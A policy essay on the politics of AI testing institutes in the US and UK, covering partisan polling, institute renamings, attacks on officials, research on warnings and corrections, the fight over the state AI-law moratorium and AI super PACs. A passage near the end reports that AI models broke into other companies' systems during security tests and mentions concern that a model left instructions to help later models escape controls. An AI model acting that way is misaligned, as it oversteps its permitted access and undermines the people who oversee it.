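The most useful comparison of wordings is AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute, a think tank that favors stricter oversight, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels in June 2026. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight descriptions of it. The exact questions, with answers by party, are in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

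| What the question proposed | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests of advanced models for national security risks | 56% | 65% |
| A formal safety review before release | 64% | 66% |
| Safety standards led by the government instead of companies | 67% | 61% |
| Required instead of voluntary review | 70% | 62% |
| A safety review like the one for new drugs, instead of light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% |

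Republicans responded more favorably than Democrats to national security tests, while Democrats responded much more favorably to a comparison with drug approval. But the differences between the questions went well beyond a word, since some asked people to choose between two policies, others asked them to support or oppose one, and each gave different objections. With about 350 people from each party, a gap of seven or eight points could also arise by chance.

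The institute understates the partisan differences. It calls them "negligible" and says the widest was 11 points, on export controls, but its own figures include a 12-point gap on the comparison with drugs. There was also a 17-point gap when the only choices were banning more powerful systems for now or leaving AI unregulated. Still, most Republicans favored every version in the table, including those that used the word "safety", and two-thirds of each party wanted Congress to authorize the federal testing office. Dropping "safety" from the center's name was therefore unlikely to win over many Republican voters, because most already accepted the work.

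Surveys with better samples also find majorities in both parties. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,320 adults from a randomly recruited panel about the government's efforts to regulate AI. Four in five Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said it had done too little. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported an equally wide gap in a September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans saying AI was moving too quickly. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) described a new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce rules to a national sample of 2,509 adults from panels that people choose to join, and 85 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans supported it.

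Trust in the government as a regulator depends much more on who is president, which no choice of name would change. In 2024, under Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). By February 2026, a year into Trump's second term, the figures were 61 percent for Republicans and 74 percent for Democrats. This may be why Democrats were less supportive than Republicans of national security tests, since that question described work the Trump administration was already doing.

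### Party signals

People often judge an unfamiliar policy by which politicians back or oppose it. In two survey experiments on an imaginary trade agreement, support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed the deal or that the other party supported it. Favorable signals had little effect. If AI testing works the same way, an attack by one party's leaders would reduce support for an institute more than their endorsement would raise it, and an institute known as one president's project would be at a lasting disadvantage.

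The one large experiment on AI that varied a politician's party gives a more hopeful result. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with extra respondents in five Republican-leaning states and Michigan. They told each person that the Democratic or Republican candidate in their district held one of three positions on AI, and chose the party and position at random. Trump voters and Harris voters both favored candidates from their own party who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republicans nationally were roughly neutral about candidates who supported a federal law to limit state AI rules, even though Trump had just signed an order asking for one.

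Toscano and Stone warn that people are bad at predicting their own votes. Their organization, the Institute for Family Studies, has campaigned against overriding state AI laws. The experiment tested attitudes to candidates and companies, and did not include a politician calling a testing institute a censor.

Lawmakers are probably a more important audience than voters. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad early support in both parties and attributed it partly to the absence of established party positions. They suggest that a dispute over what problem AI policy is meant to solve could end this agreement. An institute's name is a brief statement of that problem.

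The public sees less difference between the parties on AI than on immigration. In a spring 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 22 percent of both Democrats and Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, compared with 7 and 6 percent, respectively, on immigration. Congress is more divided on AI than the public. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* found a Republican consensus for light regulation and a widening gap between the parties. So an institute has a better chance of making a first impression on voters than on the members of Congress who set its budget.

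### Does renaming concede the point?

Renaming an institution under attack can look like an admission of wrongdoing. When Howard Lutnick took "safety" out of the American institute's name, he spoke of censorship, but the staff kept testing for much the same dangers. The public therefore heard that something had been wrong without learning what had changed. A new name can also make it easier to narrow an institution's work. When the British institute changed its name, it gave up work on bias and misinformation, which people encounter far more often than chemical weapons.

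An institute that narrows its work to testing for catastrophes may also lose some public interest. In a test of messages about AI risk on 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people and that the risk of human extinction had the least, in every demographic group.

The argument for a narrow claim is that an institute can defend it with evidence. If the institute says that it tests models for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, a critic has to find a test of something else to show that it has overreached. If it says that it protects society from AI's harms, critics can use almost any research by its staff or partners against it. A testing institute also needs legislators and officials to tolerate it, but it doesn't need to mobilize the public. People can support tests for dangerous abilities without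 marching for them. The remit of Britain's AI Security Institute includes fraud and child sexual abuse, so "security" can also cover harms in ordinary life.

A new name can also let a hostile superior keep an institution while claiming to have reformed it, and Lutnick may have used one that way. The institute's survival was still uncertain two months before he published the new name. If the alternative was closure, the new name was a minor concession.

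The reply is stronger if the institution narrows its work early and gives its own reasons. Peter Kyle said what the British institute would not do without accusing anyone of having done it. The American change followed the critics' account of the past, which is worth resisting. Even when an institution narrows its work early and on its own terms, the gain is modest, and an institute on its third name in three years has had little chance to become familiar.

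### Four targets

Opponents criticized four officials for different reasons: Nina Jankowicz for her past posts, Chris Krebs for saying that the 2020 election was secure, Paul Christiano for his ties to donors and AI companies, and Collin Burns for his recent job at Anthropic. Krebs made his statement as part of his job, but anyone could have found what the other three were criticized for before they were appointed.

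A director with no published opinions about Trump would probably only have delayed the attack on the disinformation board. DHS could have hired such a director from among FEMA's managers and put the disinformation experts in less visible posts.

Krebs's case is the best evidence against relying on a bipartisan or friendly leader for protection. Trump had appointed him and Republican election officials trusted him, but neither helped once he contradicted Trump about losing the election.

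Christiano drew more personal criticism than Burns but lasted far longer. One likely reason is that he ranked below the director, so removing him would have made less of a statement. Another is that Burns arrived while the administration was fighting Anthropic. Jade Leung came to the British institute from OpenAI and has held a senior post there under governments of both main parties, which suggests that a former employer disqualifies someone only when the government is in a dispute with it.

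Nobody seems to have attacked Chris Fall, the scientist and first-term Trump official who replaced Burns. The White House still left the center out of the main decisions on Anthropic's models, and Fall was gone by late July. A low-profile director gives critics less to attack but may also have less influence in a dispute between cabinet members.

Polling offers a little guidance on who should speak. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that Americans most trusted independent experts outside both government and the industry to regulate AI. But this group excludes nearly everyone a government institute could employ. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults also found that the parties differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's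 interests in mind.

The messenger's party seems to matter when the subject is already partisan. In *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, Benegal and Scruggs (2018) gave people corrections from different partisan sources, and those from Republicans speaking against their party's apparent interest were the most persuasive. An American institute accused by Republicans would benefit from having a Republican who can answer, perhaps a deputy or the chair of an advisory board. Andrew Natsios played this role for USAID. His explanations did not stop Representative Luna, but her audience may have been easier to persuade than she was.

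The easiest precaution is to prepare for the likely complaint about an appointment. An institute can read a candidate's old posts before the announcement, since opponents will read them within hours of it. On the first day, it can publish the person's past employers and funders and the decisions they will stay out of.

### Silence, correction and warning

Silence has worked poorly in these cases, and late correction has done little better. DHS let opponents describe its disinformation board for four days without giving its own account. Stanford publicly rebutted the 22 million figure months after the claim began to spread, and the rebuttal did not stop it. We can't tell from these cases whether a faster reply would have worked, so experiments on public opinion are useful.

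A 2015 experiment by Toby Bolsen and James Druckman studied the politicization of science, by which they mean stressing the normal uncertainty of research to cast doubt on what scientists agree about. *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Bolsen 2018) reports the results. A nationally representative sample of 2,484 people answered questions about either fracking or carbon nanotubes, tiny structures with possible uses in energy. Bolsen and Druckman randomly assigned people to one of six groups and measured support for the technology on a scale from 1 to 7.

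| What people read | Fracking | Carbon nanotubes |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Scientific findings | 5.93 | 6.06 |
| Findings with a politicizing claim | 2.02 | 2.40 |
| The same, after a warning | 5.56 | 5.39 |
| The same, followed by a correction | 3.72 | 4.00 |
| The same, with a correction and a prompt to be accurate | 4.71 | 4.60 |

The warning preserved most of the findings' effect, while the correction only returned people to about where they would have been with no information. The politicizing claim also made people more anxious, and the warning prevented nearly all of that increase.

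These effects are very large for a survey experiment. It would be very unusual for one message to move people almost four points on a seven-point scale in public life, where they also hear replies, forget things and ignore most of what they read. The order of the results is therefore safer to trust than their size.

Bolsen and Druckman then tried the same approach on climate change, with 924 Democrats and Republicans, and it failed. A statement of the scientific consensus raised belief in human-caused warming among less knowledgeable people of both parties. A politicizing claim erased the gain, and neither a warning nor a correction restored it. Knowledgeable Democrats held their view despite the claim, while knowledgeable Republicans did not respond to the consensus statement. Each group had only about 35 to 57 people per condition, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

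Other researchers got better results on the same subject. Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017) that a misleading petition cancelled the effect of a consensus message in an online sample of 2,167 Americans. A general warning about political groups' tactics preserved about a third of the effect. A detailed warning, which explained that the petition's signatures included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, preserved about two-thirds. The detailed warning may have worked better because people can remember a specific trick more easily than advice to be on guard. It worked about equally well for Democrats, Republicans and independents. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach are similarly optimistic in *Scientific agreement can neutralize politicization of facts* (2018).

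Warnings also wear off. For *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2021), Rakoen Maertens and colleagues ran three small experiments, of 151 to 194 people each, with an online game that teaches players how misinformation works. The benefit lasted at least three months when they tested players regularly, but without those reminders it was no longer significant after two months. The campaigns against CISA and the Stanford researchers lasted years, so one warning at the start would not have been enough.

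Election research is closest to the cases here. John Carey and colleagues (2025) found that both advance rebuttals and corrections from credible sources raised confidence in elections in the United States and Brazil. CISA's Rumor Control page was an advance rebuttal of this kind. It may well have persuaded some voters, but it did not persuade President Trump, who fired Krebs.

How much of this applies to AI institutes is uncertain. They resemble nanotubes more than climate change in that few people have a view of them and the parties have not taken fixed positions. That favors warning people now, before they learn from an attack which side to take. But the experiments concern scientific facts, whereas critics of AI institutes accuse them of bad motives, such as wanting to censor. None of these studies tested a warning from the accused body itself, which has an obvious interest in discrediting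 its critics. The people who closed the State Department's center were members of Congress, who are probably more like the knowledgeable partisans whose views did not change.

A warning can also do harm, because it repeats the accusation to people who had never heard it and would protect an institution from deserved criticism just as well as from undeserved criticism. An honest version would name the specific false claim and leave room for real complaints. A testing institute could say at its launch that some people will accuse it of grading political opinions, that it does not grade them, and that its full list of tests is open to inspection.

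### Opening the records

Such a warning needs records to support it, and publishing them carries risks. The Election Integrity Partnership's report gave the correct number of links, but this did not stop the 22 million figure from circulating, and the report also contained the passage about the First Amendment that helped critics most. An institution that plans to open its files should expect opponents to read them closely, which is a good reason to write more carefully and drop any work it couldn't defend in public.

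Records have been most useful with audiences that check them. The partnership's ticket log helped defeat Jill Hines in court, but only after three years. In 2026, Britain's institute investigated its own testing failure and was the first to publish the facts, so critics had no cover-up to expose.

The American center would struggle to follow this example because it no longer seems able to publish its tests of American models. If a Democrat accused it of going easy on a company close to the White House, or a Republican accused it of testing for political opinions, it could deny the charge but not release the results that would settle it.

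## Coalitions: who defended the institutions and whether it helped

Most of the institutions in these cases had defenders, who could usually offer only public statements, though a few could supply money, votes or lawyers. The table also includes Britain's institute and the 2025 fight over state AI laws for comparison.

| What was under attack | Main defenders | What they delivered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
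| Disinformation Governance Board | DHS itself | A late fact sheet and interviews | Closed within four months |
| CISA's election program | Election officials of both parties, members of Congress | Letters and an instruction from Congress | Most of the program gone, money unpaid in September 2026 |
| University election centers | The two universities | Legal defense, and secure jobs at Washington | Lawsuit defeated, Stanford's election work ended |
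| Global Engagement Center | State Department, some members of Congress | A proposed extension with safeguards | Expired |
| US testing center | AI companies, safety groups, sponsors in both parties | Endorsements, models to test, $10 million a year | Survived, but stopped publishing tests of American models |
| UK AISI | Ministers of both main parties, security agencies | A growing budget and access to the prime minister | Largely intact |
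| State AI laws | Governors, attorneys general, child safety groups, artists, unions | A 99 to 1 vote in the Senate | No federal law overriding them by December 2026 |

Congress eventually sided with the election officials, but CISA still did not pay. Stanford's legal defense helped more, though it did not save the researchers' jobs. Of the American coalitions, only the one defending state AI laws clearly won.

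### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

In July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz proposed an amendment to replace the bill authorizing the AI Safety Institute with a ten-year moratorium on the regulations in President Biden's executive order. Axios reported that the amendment had no co-sponsors. In May 2025, as chairman of the Commerce Committee, Cruz suggested a moratorium on state AI laws at a hearing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation".

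Republicans put the moratorium into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Cruz first required states to comply with it to receive their share of a $42 billion broadband program. After the Senate parliamentarian asked him to rewrite that condition, he instead offered states access to a new $500 million fund, according to StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had renamed the AI Safety Institute earlier that month, called the moratorium a matter of national security.

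Opposition to the moratorium was unusually broad. More than 260 state legislators, from all 50 states, signed a letter against it, and 40 state attorneys general called it "irresponsible". Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary, led a letter from most Republican governors. Parents whose children had died as a result of online harms also wrote, including Megan Garcia, who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collects statements from a dockworkers' union, a writers' guild, a church's media ministry and a road safety group that wanted to keep state rules on self-driving cars.

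These groups agreed on little else, but each could name a state law it stood to lose. The country music industry had championed Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of an artist's voice. State legislators had written the laws, and attorneys general enforced them. Congress had passed no federal law to replace them, so even people who preferred a single national standard had a reason to vote no.

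Cruz tried to split the coalition by negotiating a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, over the last weekend of June. It cut the ban to five years and exempted laws protecting children and performers, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A group of more than 130 organizations pointed out that states had written many of these laws specifically for AI, so they burden AI systems by design. Americans for Responsible Innovation said that even the ELVIS Act would fall under the ban. The drafting was a serious mistake because it gave the musicians and parents no reason to leave the coalition.

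Blackburn withdrew on Monday, June 30, and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted it after 4 a.m. the next day. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it, and even Cruz voted for it.

The margin exaggerates the strength of the opposition. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed, and Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, agreed that it had looked as if it might survive hours earlier. Republicans held 53 seats, so four Republicans voting with every Democrat could strike it. Once it was clearly going to lose, nobody had much reason to defend it. Republican leaders were also trying to hold votes together for the tax bill and had little to gain from a long fight over AI.

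Cruz responded much as critics of CISA and the AI Safety Institute had, blaming China, California's Democratic governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups" that wanted "woke AI". Brown and O'Brien (2025) pointed out in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who also opposed the provision. A former Trump press secretary was leading the opposition, which made it hard to present as left-wing. Blackburn used the complaint about censorship against the provision, warning that it could let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives".

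### The administration's later moves against state laws

Trump brought back part of the plan five months later. His executive order of December 11, 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge states' AI rules in court. It also cut off some broadband money for states whose rules were "onerous", a condition much like the one Cruz had first tried to attach. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override some state AI laws.

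The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued at each step that the administration cannot override state law by itself, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). None of the administration's measures is a statute, and courts have yet to settle the question. But states can weaken their laws before a court rules. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, Colorado replaced the law with one that mainly requires notices. EPIC said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the change, since Colorado had amended the law before.

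In August the Justice Department also supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The ban is close to the kind of law that Blackburn and the child safety groups had fought to protect.

Congress has not reversed the coalition's victory. The three-year override in the draft Great American AI Act lost the support of most Democrats. The draft's sponsors also have a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

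The coalition's influence depended on where the decision was made, not just on its strength. In the Senate, Cruz needed a majority, and the coalition could deny him one by winning over a few Republicans. The December order needed no vote, so the same governors and parents had no vote to block. The states are protected now because the president cannot repeal their laws. His administration has to win in court or persuade a state to back down. The US testing center has no such protection because it is part of the administration.

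### Sixty signatures for the institute

On paper, support for the American institute was almost as impressive. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill to authorize it in July 2024. The bill had three Republican sponsors, and more than 45 companies and advocacy groups had just urged its passage. In October the technology trade association ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation organized a letter asking congressional leaders to authorize the institute in law by the end of the year (ITI and ARI, 2024). More than 60 organizations signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Lockheed Martin, several universities and groups that campaign for strict AI safety rules.

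Congress did not pass the bill, and some of its support was shallower than it looked. Blackburn sponsored it, but in her statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, she praised its projects with national laboratories such as Oak Ridge, which is in Tennessee, and the prospect of detecting fentanyl, and did not mention the institute. No governors, attorneys general or unions signed the October letter. The signatories wanted the institute to be permanent, but few would have suffered if it had stayed temporary, and none seems to have made support for another bill conditional on this one.

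The companies' support continued in June 2026, when Altman went to Washington to ask for more money for AI testing at the Commerce Department, and for scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. He also asked Congress not to require companies to get approval before releasing a model. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson called their meeting productive and spoke of a "light touch" framework.

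Less than a week later, news broke of the halt to the center's publications. Altman's request was compatible with the halt, since he had asked for staff and money, and a company can benefit from private testing without wanting the results published. The halt took away what outside researchers and the public valued most but left the companies with most of what they wanted.

The center's supporters in Congress also had no vote to withhold, because neither the removal of Collin Burns nor the halt to publication required a law. Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to allow publication where possible. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, took a harder line in an August letter to Lutnick, demanding reasons for the removal of Burns, the missing pages about testing agreements and the block on reports (Khanna, 2026).

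Khanna mainly complained that the center had reportedly stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Trump's own AI Action Plan had directed the center to study both, so the complaint was fair and hard for the administration to call partisan. But Khanna also asked whether the center would test future Chinese models for "disinformation, misinformation, propaganda". That wording invites the charge the center has most reason to avoid, much as Senator Padilla's wording did in the letter about CISA. As a member of the minority, Khanna also could not compel an answer.

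### When allies become a liability

Company endorsements helped critics allege regulatory capture. In 2024 a senior Republican Senate aide told Axios that the Biden administration's approach showed evidence of it, and pointed to officials who had worked in the technology industry. The center's allies have since given critics on the left an argument too. The companies do not have to change a product because of the testers' findings, and Altman wants to keep it that way, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. A critic could fairly call this free testing with no obligations. The center could best answer by publishing results that sometimes embarrass the companies, but it no longer seems able to do so.

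Support from a wide range of companies offers the center some protection. OpenAI, Google and Meta compete with Anthropic, so a list of supporters that includes all four is poor evidence that one of them controls the center. But it is not evidence against the charge that the industry as a whole controls it.

Relying on one donor or one company is more dangerous. It let Republicans portray the institute's experts as a single network, and Burns probably lost the director's post because of a past job at Anthropic. The center cannot easily stop hiring from the companies, though. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that it should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. If that is the plan, the center needs people from several companies. Otherwise, a dispute with one of them could leave it without much of its staff.

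The most credible defenders of an institution are people who use its work but gain nothing from the industry. County clerks were such defenders for CISA. The testing center has few, though attorneys general and state technology officers could join them if the center gave them useful advice on buying AI systems or investigating harm.

### Political committees on both sides

The industry has aimed its own campaign spending at lawmakers. Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had not itself given to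 super PACs (Hoodline, *Sam Altman Blitzes D.C. as Trump World Scrambles Over New AI Rules*, 2026).

A rival network, Public First, formed months later to support stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and the company has given millions to an affiliated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, so neither is partisan in the usual sense.

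*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races. More than $21 million went to a single Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Public First spent even more supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The result might scare legislators who are considering writing AI laws, but it did not send someone with the opposite view on AI safety to Congress.

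The networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the vote that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost after her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, but it was a bad year for Republicans generally, so we can infer little from these losses about the power of AI money. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which suggests that being the industry's candidate had become a disadvantage.

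Neither network seems to have campaigned against the testing center, and OpenAI wants it to have more money. But Anthropic finances Public First, which campaigns for regulation, and former Anthropic staff are natural recruits for the center. This creates an indirect risk, because a critic can cite both facts to suggest bias without showing that either influenced a test. Public First may therefore help state legislators more than it helps the testers.

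### Whether the summer's incidents changed the parties

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during security tests. Democrats reacted most strongly. On August 10 Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, asked Speaker Johnson for hearings at which AI chief executives would testify under oath. Casar and 28 other members also sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether any model had left instructions to help later models escape its controls. Senator Bernie Sanders told three companies to pause development.

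Some Republicans also acted. Nathaniel Moran of Texas joined Democrat Ted Lieu on a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system shut down and fine a company up to $20 million a day for refusing. Fifteen Republican attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. Representative Jay Obernolte said the attack underscored "the urgency of CAISI's mission", but his bill to authorize the center did not advance further.

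In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to set up a comprehensive framework for regulating AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). Five days later, US Attorney General Todd Blanche rejected new AI laws, saying "We don't need it" (Charles, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*, 2026). The same day, the White House presented an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

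The incidents brought some Republicans, especially state officials, closer to the Democrats and made it harder to dismiss the dangers as imaginary, but the administration and the Speaker kept their positions. Winning over attorneys general did not reopen the center's publications, because the people who had closed them had not changed their minds.

### Who could make an attack costly

The coalition against the moratorium had leverage because its members could influence Republican senators, who were voting on a bill their leaders badly wanted. State governments burden Washington by keeping their laws, because federal lawyers must then challenge each one. Stanford's three-year fight also burdened its opponents, although they probably spent much less than Stanford did.

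Election officials have weaker leverage. Some now withhold information from CISA, which damages the agency's work but harms other states more than it harms the people who cut the program. Civil liberties groups, trade associations and members of the minority party could only object. Democrats will gain power in January 2027, when they take the House and can schedule hearings and issue subpoenas about the center. But they still could not make the administration publish a report without a new law, which Trump could veto.

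The AI companies have leverage that they haven't used. The center depends on their voluntary cooperation, so several companies could jointly agree to provide new models only if the center may publish a summary of its findings. If the administration refused, it would have fewer models to test, though it might then make testing compulsory, which OpenAI has lobbied against. The companies would also have to want their own weaknesses published.
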